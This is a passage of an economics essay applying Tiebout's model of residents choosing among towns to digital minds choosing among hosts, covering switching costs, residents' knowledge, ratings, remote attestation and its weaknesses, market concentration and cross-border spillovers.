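In the model, all members of a group are interchangeable, but people care about particular friends. Suppose ten friends live with one host, each values the company of each of the others at $100 a year, and a rival host offers services worth $600 a year more to each of them for the same fee. A mind that moved by itself would gain $600 but lose $900 worth of company, so all ten stay. Their host could raise its fee by almost $300 a year before any of them would move alone.

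If five of them moved together, each would lose the company of five friends and still be $100 better off. The other five would then have good reason to follow. But real circles of friends overlap. Each of the ten would probably also have friends in other circles, so the group that needed to move together might include much of the host's population.

This problem would be smaller if minds could live with one host and visit friends who lived with another. People can already keep accounts on two platforms, though Lynham and Neary's model doesn't allow this. For digital minds, visiting would require hosts that were close enough together for conversation and willing to connect their worlds. A host with poor services and many residents would have the most to lose from connecting, since its residents might be staying mainly for the company.

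## What residents know about where they live

Even if a resident could keep her income and friends wherever she lived, she would still have to know where to go. To fully meet Tiebout's assumption about knowledge, she must know what her own town provides and charges, know what other towns offer, and be able to tell whether a town keeps its promises.

The promises in Tiebout's examples are easy to check, because anyone who walks to the beach can see whether there is a lifeguard. Other promises are harder to check. If a fire brigade claims it can reach any house in five minutes, most households will never find out whether this is true. Much of what a host would sell is also hard to check. A mind that pays for a backup may learn whether the backup works only after something has gone wrong.

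### What surveys found

Californians' moves away from toxic emissions suggest that people notice some local conditions, but many people know little about their local governments. In a 1989 study, the political scientists William Lyons and David Lowery used surveys to compare residents of Jefferson County, Kentucky, where many small cities surrounded Louisville, with residents of Lexington, where one government served the whole county. As Boettke, Coyne and Leeson (2011) recount in *Quasimarket failure*, people in Jefferson County struggled to say which of eleven basic services their own city provided. Critics of competition among towns attribute this confusion to the overlapping governments, which also make it easier for incompetent officials to blame others for their failures.

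Lowery, Lyons and DeHoog (1990), in *Institutionally-induced attribution errors*, developed a way to separate what residents think of a service from the effect of crediting or blaming the wrong government for it. Such mistakes matter most to voters, who may vote out the wrong officials. A family choosing a house can often ignore them, because it can move to a street where it likes the policing without knowing whether the city or the county employs the officers. But if a family moves to the next city to get away from policing it dislikes, without realising that the county polices both, it will have paid to move and still have the same police force.

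Digital minds could make the same mistake if one company, the host, ran their hardware and another, the operator, set the rules of their world. If the world slowed down, the operator could blame the host's machines and the host could blame the operator's software. A mind that believed the wrong company would replace the one that wasn't at fault, so its choice would be poor evidence of what it wanted.

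*Local Government Structure and Performance* (Boyne, 1992) reviewed American research and found that areas divided among many local governments tended to spend less. This is weak evidence that competition makes towns more efficient, since lower spending could mean less waste or simply fewer services. Still, it is unclear why competition would affect spending at all when many residents don't know what their towns do.

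Teske, Schneider and colleagues (1993), in *Establishing The Micro Foundations of a Macro Theory*, answered that a market can work even if most customers are ignorant. A few informed customers who shop around may be enough to make suppliers compete, which then benefits everyone else. Teske and colleagues tested this by surveying more than 500 households on Long Island, New York.

Only 20% of the survey's respondents could say whether their school district's spending was above average, about average or below average for the 71 districts in their county, according to Boettke and colleagues. Random guessing among the three answers would be right about a third of the time, so many respondents probably either declined to guess or shared the same wrong idea. They could have looked the answer up, because their districts held budget votes every year. But a family choosing between two districts doesn't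 need to know how either compares with the other 69.

The Long Island argument depends on who is informed. Teske and colleagues emphasise people who compare places before they choose. Boettke and colleagues instead read the survey as showing that people learn more the longer they live in a community. Long-standing residents can use what they know to vote or to decide whether to leave, but they have already chosen their town. If they are the main informed group, the survey gives less support to the idea that well-informed newcomers keep towns competitive.

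In 1995 Lowery, Lyons and DeHoog challenged the survey evidence in the *American Political Science Review*, the journal that had published it, and Teske and his co-authors defended it. A survey of what residents know could not settle the matter without evidence that towns with more informed movers provide better services for the money, after allowing for the possibility that such movers pick towns that are already well run.

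Other surveys are mixed on how much people know. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2007 telephone survey of 993 Philadelphians by Lee Shaker, who concluded that when researchers ask about local as well as national affairs, people know more about politics than earlier studies had found. Yet 39% of respondents answered fewer than a third of the local political questions correctly. People also seem to want more information than they get. In the national survey that *What have we learned from two years of data on local information needs?* reports, the share of Americans who called a local topic important exceeded the share satisfied with the available information by 21 to 46 percentage points, depending on the topic.

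### How a few informed residents could protect the rest

Suppose that a host charges all its minds the same fee, and that each mind adds m dollars a year to its profit, which is the fee minus the cost of serving one more mind. The host could save x dollars a year per mind by quietly making worse backups. A share s of the residents would notice and leave, and the rest would stay. Its profit per original resident would change from m to (1 − s)(m + x), so the cut loses money if

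s > x/(m + x)

Suppose a host's profit per resident, m, is $100. A cut in quality that saves $10 per resident would lose the host money if more than about 9% of residents noticed and left. For a cut that saves $50 per resident, the threshold is about 33%. An informed tenth of the population would therefore deter the small cut but not the large one, so they can protect the other residents only if enough of those residents would notice a large cut themselves.

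It might take fewer informed residents than this example suggests to make a cut unprofitable. Much of a host's cost is fixed, so it might charge $1,000 a year for a mind that adds only $100 to its costs. In that case m is $900, which the host loses with each departure, and the $50 cut loses money if just over 5% of residents would leave.

Informed home buyers can protect other people in a town through house prices. A family that leaves because the schools are bad usually sells its house to another family, so the town may not lose a taxpayer. But informed buyers offer less for the house, which gives every owner a reason to complain. A buyer who knows nothing about the schools may also pay the lower price. A host's residents would have no house to sell, and the host would set their fee.

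The argument also assumes that informed residents want what everyone else wants. If the people who compare towns are mostly parents, competition for them may produce better schools at the expense of retired people who would rather pay less tax. Among digital minds, those that run fastest might compare hosts most carefully, since they would have more time to study each offer. Hosts competing for them might spend heavily on speed when most residents would prefer better backups.

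Finally, informed residents protect others only if the town has to treat everyone alike. Towns roughly meet this condition for many services. A council can neglect a poor neighbourhood, but it can't easily give one household a better school budget than the one next door. A host could give some minds better terms than others on almost anything it supplied to each separately, including processing speed and backups, and could charge each a different fee.

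Suppose that 10% of a host's residents would notice the $50 cut, and that m is again $100. If the host cut everyone's backups, the informed minds would leave and the host would earn $135 per original resident. If it cut only the backups of the other 90%, nobody would leave and it would earn $145. The informed minds would still get good service, but their presence would not protect the other residents.

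To offer better terms only to the minds that were paying attention, a host would have to know which ones they were. It could watch for those that asked to inspect its machines or requested quotes from rivals. Companies already do something similar when they offer discounts to customers who call to cancel a subscription. A host that could interpret its residents' thoughts might even see who was considering leaving.

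Uninformed residents would keep more of their protection when they had to share a service with informed ones. If a host allowed fraud in a public square, for example, both groups would encounter it unless the host filtered what each resident saw. For other services, a contract could require equal treatment, but someone would have to check that the host complied. Undercover testers could do this by comparing the service they received with the service known inspectors received.

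### When the most demanding residents leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that an organisation can get worse when dissatisfied customers are able to leave. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, and they are also the most likely to complain effectively. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who might have forced it to improve sent their goods by road instead, and the railway could rely on public money to replace the lost revenue.

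One problem for the informed-minority argument is that the threat to leave protects other residents only while the informed ones remain. Suppose a host misjudges its residents and makes a cut that drives away every mind that notices. It loses their income, but it can then make a second cut without losing anyone else. It will have a reason to improve only if it needs new residents and some of them know its record.

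Hirschman's argument is strongest when the organisation can survive losing income. A host funded by subsidies, or one whose remaining residents would lose all their friends by leaving, might decline for a long time. A host with a thin profit margin and many newcomers to attract would be in more danger. Easy moving could therefore help alert minds escape a bad host while leaving the others with nobody to speak for them.

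### Publishing a rating

A government could try to inform every resident better by publishing a simple measure of each town's services. Florida did this for schools by giving them letter grades. In *What's in a Grade?*, Figlio and Lucas (2004) compared sales of the same Florida houses at different dates, which removes the effect of differences that don't change over time, such as location. They found that the grades affected house prices and where families lived, beyond the effects of the test scores and other measures used to calculate the grades.

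A letter grade can exaggerate a small difference. If a B requires a pass rate of 50%, a school at 51% gets a B and one at 49% gets a C, although a few pupils could account for the gap. In an earlier version of the study, which covered one medium-sized Florida school district, Figlio and Lucas concluded that such arbitrary distinctions had major effects on house prices, so families were responding to the label as well as to the schools.

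Chance also had a large influence on the schools' grades, and Figlio and Lucas think this is why the grades' effect on house prices and where people lived shrank over time. Buyers seem to have learned that one year's grade was a poor guide to the next. This is encouraging for competition because it suggests that people can learn how much to trust a rating. But a family that paid extra for a house in the first year because a school had been lucky could not get its money back.

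Ratings of hosts would have a similar problem with rare disasters. Suppose a careful host has a 5% chance of a serious security failure each year and a careless one has a 20% chance. Over three years, the careful host has an 86% chance of a clean record, but the careless one has a 51% chance. A rating that counted only failures would give many careless hosts a perfect score. To tell the two apart more reliably, raters would have to inspect how each host worked.

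### What a digital mind could find out for itself

A digital mind might not know whether its host has paused, slowed or copied it. Residents of a town may not know what their council spends, but they don't face this uncertainty. If a host paused a mind and later restarted it from exactly the same state, nothing inside the mind would record the gap. If the host ran the mind and its whole world at half speed, everything would look normal from inside. Copying is even harder to detect, because the copy could run on another machine and leave the original untouched.

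An outside clock could help a mind check how fast its host is running it. The mind sends the clock a random number, and the clock returns that number with the time, digitally signed so that the host can't forge the reply. The random number stops the host from passing off an old reply as a new one. The mind starts counting its own seconds when the first reply arrives and stops when it sends a second request. Message delays can only add to the outside time measured, so they might make a host look slower than it is, but never faster.

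Suppose a digital mind has paid to run at 1,000 times human speed, and it checks its speed by counting seconds against messages from an outside clock. If it counts 10,000 seconds while the clock advances by ten, it got the speed it paid for. If the clock advances by 20, the mind may have run at half that speed, or the messages may have been late. This test works only if the host has not altered the mind's count or memory. A host willing to edit the mind could make it remember a good result.

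Editing might leave traces outside the host's control. A mind could send a diary to a friend on another host and later compare it with what it remembered. If the two disagreed, the mind would know that something had gone wrong, but its memory might have changed without any editing, as human memories do. The diary could also reveal only changes to things the mind had thought to write down, so it might miss a subtle change in the mind's loyalty to the host.

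A digital mind could also learn about a rival host in a way no human family can, by sending a copy of itself to live there and report back. At 1,000 times human speed, the copy could live there for a month in about 43 minutes of outside time. It would know what the original liked, so its opinion would be more useful than a stranger's review. This raises a separate ethical question about whether anyone should create a person for this purpose.

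If a digital mind sent a copy of itself to try out a rival host, the host would have good reason to treat the copy well, as a restaurant would if it recognised a critic. The copy would also learn little from a short trial about what the host would do in ten years, once the mind had friends there and would find it harder to leave. The trial is risky too, because the host would hold everything the mind knew. It might keep the copy after the visit, or alter the copy's report before sending it home.

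Minds that already had copies living elsewhere could compare reports without a trial. If a host secretly mistreated 1% of its residents at random, ten reports would have about a 10% chance of including one from a victim, but 300 reports would have a 95% chance. Comparing reports would work less well against a host that chose its victims, since it could avoid minds that wrote to their copies. It would also fail if the host could rewrite the reports.

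### Audits and attestation

A mind could instead rely on outside auditors, who could visit the building, inspect the machines and read the software. But the host could change the software after they left. Remote attestation is a way to check what is running without a visit. It uses a processor that can run software in a protected area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, which is supposed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner.

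A mind that wanted to move into such a machine could proceed as follows.

1. Before it leaves, the mind or someone it trusts sends the new host's processor a random number.
2. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software in its protected area. Any change to the software would almost certainly change the fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret attestation key that the host is not supposed to be able to read.
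4. The mind checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's records, and checks that the fingerprint matches software that auditors have examined.
5. The mind travels in encrypted form, and someone it trusts releases the key to decrypt it only to the machine that passed the test.

A mind should check a host before moving, while it can still refuse to go, because after the move the host might be able to alter its conclusions. If the system works, the host can store and power the mind but can read or edit it only in ways that the approved software allows.

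Even perfect attestation would identify the software a host runs without showing that it is harmless. For that, a mind would have to rely on how well the auditors understood the software. Attestation also can't stop the host from cutting the power, or prove that no other copy of the mind exists, because a previous host may have made one before the mind moved. The mind would still need an outside clock to know whether it was running at the promised speed.

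Real attestation also has a serious weakness against anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers disclosed the TEE.fail attack, which uses a small device fitted between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, also requires control of the operating system's kernel, and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the device at about $1,000. Schneier points out that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against attackers with physical access.

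The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data encrypted with the same key always produces the same scrambled text. An attacker who records the scrambled text can recognise when a value recurs, or put an old value back. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, attacks on Intel's systems can extract the attestation key, which lets an attacker sign a false statement about what a machine is running. The researchers told the trade publication SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which many AI systems run on.

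The most likely attacker of a digital mind would be its host, which would have physical access to the hardware every day. The host could use a device to steal a key from a machine, then remove the device so that the machine looked normal to inspectors. It could then run minds without protection while still sending newcomers convincing proof that they would be protected. Today's cloud customers face the same weakness, but a digital mind would have more at stake than the data they usually risk, because the host would be running the mind itself.

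Engineers could make this attack harder by using encryption that scrambles the same data differently each time, though this would probably run slower and use more memory. Other flaws could be exploited without a device. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2023 attack that used only software to defeat AMD's protection against tampering, and a 2024 attack that extracted the weights of AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw that let someone load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Manufacturers can repair many such flaws, but a mind that moved in before the repair might never know whether its host had exploited one.

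A large emulation would have to trust many machines. If it needed a petabyte of memory and each machine held a terabyte, it would be spread across 1,000 machines. If each machine independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 63%. That machine would hold only a small part of the mind, but that part might be enough for an attacker to learn a secret or change a memory.

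A mind could reduce the danger by choosing a site where the company running the software has no access to the hardware and guards from a different organisation watch the machines continuously. The host could then cheat only with the guards' help. The mind would have to check a promise about the guards instead of one about the host's machines.

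## The number and variety of places to choose from

A resident gains little from knowing what every town offers if no town offers what she wants. Tiebout's third assumption is only that there are many communities, but his argument also requires them to differ, because a family that picks one of a hundred identical suburbs reveals nothing about its tastes.

### How many places a good fit takes

If residents disagree only about whether to have a golf course, two towns can satisfy everyone. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten independent questions make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and ten questions with three possible answers each make 59,049. For every resident to get exactly what she wants, there must be at least one town for each combination that some resident wants.

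A country may not have enough people to fill a town for every combination of services. Ten services that a town can either offer or not make 1,024 combinations. If a town works best with 13,000 residents, as in Tiebout's example, that many towns need about 13.3 million people. Fewer towns are enough if some tastes go together. If nearly everyone who wants good schools also wants playgrounds, hardly anyone will miss towns that offer only one of them.

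Suppose, though, that all 1,024 kinds of resident are equally common. If a thousand towns offer the same bundle, the average resident gets her way on five of the ten questions, the same as with one town. If there are only two towns, but they give opposite answers to every question, she can pick the better one and get her way on an average of 6.2. Guaranteeing every resident at least nine of the ten still takes at least 94 towns, because each bundle gives that many to only 11 of the 1,024 kinds.

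Residents would need far fewer suppliers if they could buy each feature separately. Twenty suppliers, two for each of the ten features, could give everyone a perfect fit. Nobody can buy policing this way, but digital minds might get part of the benefit by choosing their host and their world separately. If the host decides five of the features and the world operator decides the other five, 32 hosts and 32 worlds cover all 1,024 combinations. This works only if every world runs on every host, because if each world runs on just one, covering every combination again takes 1,024 worlds.

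Competitors may also prefer to be alike, as the economist Harold Hotelling argued in 1929. Suppose two hosts charge the same fixed fee, and residents' ideal rules are spread evenly from 0 (very loose) to 10 (very strict). Hosts at 2.5 and 7.5 would serve residents best, leaving them 1.25 from their ideal on average. But either host can win customers by moving towards the middle, because it will still be the closest host for residents at its own end. Both end up at 5, and the average distance doubles to 2.5. This result depends on the fee being fixed, because if identical hosts could cut their fees, they would undercut each other until they made almost no profit, which gives each a reason to stay different.

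### How many governments an American can choose from

The United States had 91,438 local governments in 2025, according to *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026). Of these, 38,704 were counties, municipalities or townships, 12,535 were independent school districts, and 40,199 were special districts, which provide particular services such as fire protection or water.

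A household lives under several of the 91,438 governments at once, and its address determines which ones, so it doesn't have 91,438 separate alternatives. A family that likes one town's school district and another town's fire district can have both only by living where the two districts overlap.

Most of the 91,438 are also too far from any given household's work. There are on average about 12 municipalities and townships and four independent school districts per county government, so a household willing to look in its own county and four neighbouring ones would have about 60 towns and 20 school districts to consider. Many households have far more or far fewer, since some counties have fewer than ten local governments and school systems and others have as many as 536, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2012 Census of Governments* (2013). The Regional Plan Association's *Fragmented governance*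 counts 783 municipalities and 703 school districts in the New York metropolitan region, but they are spread over 31 counties, and few people could commute to their jobs from all of them.

Americans have also lost most of the school districts they had when Tiebout was writing. The number fell from 67,355 in 1952 to 13,506 in 2002, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, and has since dropped by about another thousand. These mergers may help explain why Rhode and Strumpf found that school taxes became more alike across districts even as moving got cheaper. When a high-tax district merges with a low-tax one, a single tax rate replaces two. Mergers don't explain as easily why spending converged across counties, since the number of counties hardly changed.

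### Whether more school districts make better schools

Caroline Hoxby's *Does Competition among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?* (2000) is the best-known test of whether more choice improves a service. Hoxby compared American metropolitan areas, measuring choice by the chance that two pupils picked at random attend school in different districts. This index is 0 in an area with one district, 0.75 with four districts of equal size and 0.9 with ten. It does not measure whether the districts differ in what they offer.

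A plain comparison of test scores could mislead, because the number of districts may depend on how good the schools are. If neighbouring districts want to merge with a successful one, areas with good schools will end up with fewer districts, and choice will look useless even if it helps. Hoxby therefore wanted something that affected the number of districts but had no other effect on how well schools teach today, and she chose streams. When travel was slow, a stream kept children from reaching a school on the other side, so areas with many streams tended to form more districts. She used the streams to predict how much choice each area would have, then checked whether areas with more predicted choice had higher scores.

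She found that they did, and that these areas had less private schooling. Little of the effect came from sorting, since pupils were about as segregated by school in areas with little choice as in areas with much. On her reading, competition made districts teach better, whether or not families gathered with others like themselves.

Jesse Rothstein (2005) reanalysed the test scores in a comment with the same title, using a corrected data set that Hoxby had released. He still found errors in it, such as several Ohio school districts placed in the Raleigh-Durham area of North Carolina. Hoxby's program also matched some pupils to schools at random, so it gave a different answer each time. When he ran it 10,000 times, the estimated effect of choice ranged from 2.17 to 8.15 points, though most runs were near the average of 5.39.

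Fixing these errors made only a modest difference. The estimate fell much further when Rothstein replaced Hoxby's hand count of larger streams from printed maps. He tried to repeat the count for a few cities and found that it required many judgement calls, such as whether to include a winding canal. Hoxby had counted five larger streams in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Rothstein counted 12, and his research assistant, working separately, counted 15. He then tried several replacements that anyone could reproduce from public data.

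| How the researcher measured streams | Estimated effect on 12th-grade reading score of raising the choice index from 0 to 1 | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoxby's published estimate | 5.77 | 1.4 to 10.1 |
| Hoxby's hand count, with Rothstein's corrections | 4.74 | 0 to 9.5 |
| All streams that end in the area | 0.68 | −5.4 to 6.8 |
| All streams that flow through the area | 0.87 | −4.6 to 6.4 |
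| Streams that cross a county line, and others | 2.04 | −3.7 to 7.8 |
| Streams over 3.5 miles long, and others | 1.35 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Plain comparison, without streams | −0.25 | −2.1 to 1.6 |

Hoxby (2005) replied that all of Rothstein's criticisms were wrong, and the *American Economic Review* published her reply in 2007. She argued that it hardly matters whether a stream is counted in one area or in every area it crosses, because 93.5% of streams stay within a single metropolitan area. Rothstein's own results support this. When he kept her hand count of larger streams and changed only how streams were assigned to areas, his estimate fell from 4.74 to 4.38.

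She also objected to a test in which he added private-school pupils, saying that he had replaced accurate information about where pupils lived with error-prone information. His tables partly support this objection too. Using her streams, his estimate had already fallen to 1.40 before he added these pupils, when he matched schools to areas by zip code and dropped some information about districts. Adding the pupils lowered it further, to 0.68. But these points don't settle whether to trust the hand count, which affects the result most.

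The two economists also disagree about the plain comparison. Without the hand count, Rothstein found no clear sign that school quality affects the number of districts, so he preferred the plain comparison, which is more precise and shows an effect near zero. Hoxby thought such comparisons were biased towards finding no effect. For someone who shares her worry but distrusts her hand count, the remaining estimates are so imprecise that most are compatible with both her published figure and zero. Rothstein accepted that the data could not rule out a large effect, and attributed this to the small number of metropolitan areas in the United States, which has only a few hundred.

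The effect is uncertain and may also be small. In one of Rothstein's estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in choice raised scores by just under 0.05 standard deviations. Hoxby's published estimate would be roughly 0.15 on the same scale. For comparison, Rothstein cites an experiment in Tennessee in which cutting class sizes from 22 to 15 raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations.

Having more school districts to choose from might not improve schools, because parents may not choose the ones that teach best. If they did, well-off families would outbid others for homes near effective schools, and the gap in test scores between their children and other pupils would be wider in areas with more districts. Rothstein looked for this pattern in *Good Principals or Good Peers?* (2004) and found no evidence of it. Parents may be choosing classmates instead, in which case a district with desirable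 families faces little pressure to teach well. Similarly, if digital minds chose hosts mainly for the other minds there, adding hosts might not improve the quality of their backups.

### A host with no natural size

Tiebout's towns are limited in size by a fixed resource, such as beach, but a host that can always buy more machines might have no such limit. If its cost per mind keeps falling as it grows, the largest host can charge the least and can lower its price further with each mind that joins. Nothing in Tiebout's model would then stop one host from taking every mind, just as no physical limit stops everyone from joining one of Lynham and Neary's platforms.

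Differences in taste might stop it. Suppose that a host has fixed costs of $1 million a year, and that some minds would pay $50 a year more to live under a small host's rules than under those of a giant rival. If the small host has n residents, each must pay $1,000,000/n towards its fixed costs, while the giant's fixed cost per mind is close to zero. The small host can survive if

1,000,000/n < 50

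so it needs more than 20,000 residents. A population of ten million minds could support at most 500 hosts of this kind. If fixed costs were $100 million, it could support only five. The number of hosts would then depend on their fixed costs and on how much minds disliked other hosts' rules.

Crowds can also be expensive in themselves. A thousand residents make about 500,000 pairs who might quarrel, and 10,000 residents make about 50 million. If settling quarrels costs an average of q dollars a year for each pair, and fixed costs are F, then the yearly cost per resident is

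F/n + q(n − 1)/2

As the population n grows, the first part falls and the second rises, so the total is lowest when n is about √(2F/q). If F is $1 million and q is two cents, the best size is 10,000 residents. Quarrels would then limit the population, as land does in Tiebout's suburbs.

However, the formula assumes that everyone might quarrel with everyone else. If each resident only deals with 200 others, the number of quarrels per head stops growing, so the limit disappears. A host could also open a new world whenever an old one reached 10,000 residents, so quarrels might limit the size of each world but not the size of the company that runs it.

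One company could offer all 1,024 bundles, each in its own world. Every resident would then get the bundle they preferred, but they would have no protection against the company's fees because they could move only to another of its worlds. This problem rarely arises with towns, since each suburb usually has its own council. The number of worlds would determine how well the rules suited digital minds, but how much an owner could take from them would depend on the number of independent owners.

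A dissatisfied group could try to found a new host, as the first settler does in the empty third town, but it would have to cover the fixed costs while the host was still small. Fear of disaster might help the new host attract customers, because a mind that worried about its current host failing or turning against it would want a backup with a different company. Even a large host with very low prices might therefore not get all of the business. But a company that only stored backups would not offer a second society to live in.

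### How different online communities are

Existing online communities give some idea of how much variety software would allow. In the game Minecraft, players build things together in a shared virtual world, and anyone with a modest computer can run a server with its own rules. A server's owner can install small programs that, for example, stop players from destroying one another's houses or let administrators expel troublemakers. Players can move to another server with almost no effort or expense.

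In *Emergence of Integrated Institutions in a Large Population of Self-Governing Communities* (2019), Seth Frey and Robert Sumner studied about 5,000 of these servers. They used the installed programs as a record of each community's rules and measured success by whether players kept coming back. Large, successful communities had more rules, covering a wider range of problems, and tended to give administrators more power. Small communities could succeed with much less. The study can't show that the rules caused the success, since a server already growing may need more of them. But it suggests that a player who wants a large community will struggle to avoid powerful administrators, even with thousands of servers to choose from.

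The legal scholars Grimmelmann and Sobel argue in *No Mods, No Masters* that online communities above a moderate size all tend to develop a bureaucracy to moderate posts, because growing communities have more disputes and only a bureaucracy can settle disputes in large numbers. They compare this to the way several unrelated animals evolved a crab-like shape.

The history of some large platforms fits their claim. Facebook's early moderators relied heavily on instinct, according to the legal scholar Kate Klonick, and the company wrote detailed rules as its users and staff became more numerous and diverse. The social network Parler promised in 2020 to allow almost any legal speech but soon began to remove posts and ban users, as the technology writer Mike Masnick documented. But well-known platforms are a biased sample, because historians are much less likely to study a community that kept informal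 rules and stayed small, or one that collapsed without moderators.

Communities that moderate in similar ways can still forbid different things. Two worlds might both have written rules, paid moderators and an appeals process, while one banned insults and the other banned only threats. This would give a mind that cared about insults a real choice. But a mind that wanted its neighbours to settle disputes in a meeting might have to live in a small world, in which case the number of large worlds would matter little to it.

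### Worlds, hosts and states

Each host's machines are located in some state, so a mind's choice of world and host also involves a choice of state. Each of these three layers decides different things. Suppose a thousand worlds run on three hosts, all in one country. A mind then has up to a thousand options for the rules of conversation, up to three for who may open its backup, and no choice about whether the law treats it as a person or as property.

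A higher layer can also reduce the choice below it. If the state requires hosts to record every conversation, none of the thousand worlds can offer privacy. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which went offline for about a month. Parler's own rules had not changed, but users who had chosen it for those rules could no longer use it.

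The design of the software can limit choice too. In *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider argues that the most popular platforms give the people who run each community nearly absolute power over it. These administrators compete for members under rules set by the platform, so someone who leaves one community because they dislike its administrator will usually find that the next administrator has the same powers. Similarly, if a host's software gave every world operator absolute power, residents could choose among many worlds, but none would have an elected government.

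Companies that run their own services often rent the machines from someone else, so counting brands can exaggerate the number of hosts. The market for rented machines is already concentrated. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each accounted for 30% to 40% of what British customers spent on cloud infrastructure, with Google well behind. If each had 35% and many small firms shared the rest, Hoxby's choice index would be about 0.75, the same as for an area with four equal school districts. These firms rent computers to businesses and do not host digital minds, and the market could look very different by the time anyone makes an emulation. But today's market suggests that a service may end up with few large suppliers even if it can expand by buying machines.

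The state is the hardest layer to leave. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in Cato Unbound's *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough* that even a very wide choice of online services can't replace the freedom to move elsewhere. A person can switch websites in seconds, but where she lives still largely determines which jobs she can get and whether her government can imprison her for her opinions. Somin estimates that about a third of the world's people live under authoritarian governments, and thinks emigration is probably their only hope of making any political choice. He also cites estimates that free migration would roughly double the world's output, though nobody has observed migration on that scale.

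Somin doubts Hirschman's worry that an organisation gets worse when its most demanding members leave. He says this happens only if those members could force through a reform that the others could not, prefer to leave even though they would probably succeed, and have a way out that the others lack. He finds it hard to see why people who could get what they want by staying would leave. But reform takes effort and benefits everyone, so a capable resident may reasonably find it easier to leave. His third condition is more useful for thinking about hosts, because if every mind could leave as easily as the most alert ones, none would be stuck at a host that got worse after others left.

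Somin's main argument would apply to digital minds with some changes. The migrants he describes have to cross a border in person and often need to live near their work. A digital mind could cross a border as data, and might keep its customers when it arrived. But unlike a human leaving a website, it would depend for its existence on machines that a government could seize. Moving to another world on the same machines, or to a rival host in the same country, would not help. To escape, it would need a foreign host with room for it, a foreign government willing to admit it, and a way to send itself abroad before its own government cut the connection.

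## Effects that cross borders

A mind that found a host it liked could still be harmed by what other hosts did. Tiebout's fifth assumption rules out such spillovers between towns, but he dropped it near the end of his article. In his examples, a town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees to prevent Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour has weak law enforcement. A town that considers only its own elms will spray less than one that also considers its neighbour's.

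Tiebout's remedy for spillovers was "some form of integration", in which towns provide a service together or leave it to a higher level of government. He gave sheriffs, state police and the FBI as examples. But he warned that economics alone could not justify a single police force for a metropolitan area if one of its towns would get less protection than before. A shared force also reduces the variety that sorting depends on. Tiebout thought spillovers did less harm where neighbouring towns wanted similar things, as in the suburbs of Westchester County, New York.

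Someone who moves can also affect other people without any town changing its policy. If she uses a school place that costs $8,000 and pays $3,000 in tax, her new neighbours have to pay the other $5,000. Her old town may have to split its fixed costs among fewer taxpayers. Economists call this a fiscal externality. Fiscal externalities arise because people move, whereas spillovers would occur even if nobody did. A town can prevent many fiscal externalities by charging newcomers the right price.

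### Rivers that cross county lines

A county has little reason to keep the last few kilometres of its river clean, because the water soon flows into the next county. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) tests whether Brazilian counties pollute more where the harm falls on their neighbours. These counties can fine polluters and decide whether to allow housing without sewers near the water. If they neglect the people downstream, a river should get dirtier as it approaches the border where it leaves a county, and rivers that cross more borders should be dirtier overall.

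Lipscomb and Mobarak studied how pollution at the same places in Brazil changed when county borders did, because places near to and far from borders may also differ in land and population. Brazil often splits its counties, and their number rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000, so a monitoring station in the middle of a county could end up near the edge of a new one. The study used 5,989 quarterly observations from 372 pairs of stations. It measured pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste, which mostly reflects sewage.

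River pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% with each kilometre closer to the border where the river left the county, and by about 3% with each extra border the river crossed. A typical county split added one border and cut the distance between a monitoring station and the next exit point from six kilometres to three. Together, the two changes raised pollution by about 9%, enough to bring water at the average station close to the level at which it is unfit for recreation.

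Counties don't split at random. A fast-growing district might be more likely to break away, and its growth might pollute the river even without a split. Lipscomb and Mobarak controlled for income, population and each location's own trend, and they found no similar pattern in the years before a split. They also found no clear pattern in pollution from soil erosion, which a county can't easily shift towards its border. Growth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

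Brazil has tried a remedy like Tiebout's, in which committees bring together the governments and water users of a whole river basin. Pollution rose by about 2.1% per kilometre towards the exit border where no committee operated, but by only 0.3% where one did. Just 339 of the 5,989 observations came from places with committees, though, and the difference could easily be chance. Lipscomb and Mobarak call this evidence suggestive. The estimates in their table also imply a rise of about 2.9% per kilometre in counties where neighbouring mayors belong to the same party and 3.0% in the others, although they say the effect disappears where the mayors share a party.

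American states also seem to neglect harm that falls outside their borders. *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, by the economist Hilary Sigman, estimates that river quality worsened by 4% because states that took over enforcement of the federal Clean Water Act neglected the states downstream. EPIC's *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers* describes research on what happened in China when borders were removed, through more than 3,000 township mergers between 2002 and 2008. When a merger meant that a polluting firm was no longer at the edge of a township but in the middle of a larger one, the firm received smaller subsidies and paid higher effective tax rates. Land prices near the old border rose.

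These findings complicate Tiebout's model because his third assumption is that there are many communities, and more communities mean more borders for pollution to cross. In *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, Hatfield and Kosec found that American metropolitan areas with more local governments had dirtier air, and estimated that the extra pollution lowered house values by at least 3%. They used natural topography to predict the number of governments, much as Hoxby used streams to predict the number of school districts, so their estimate depends on topography not affecting air quality in other ways.

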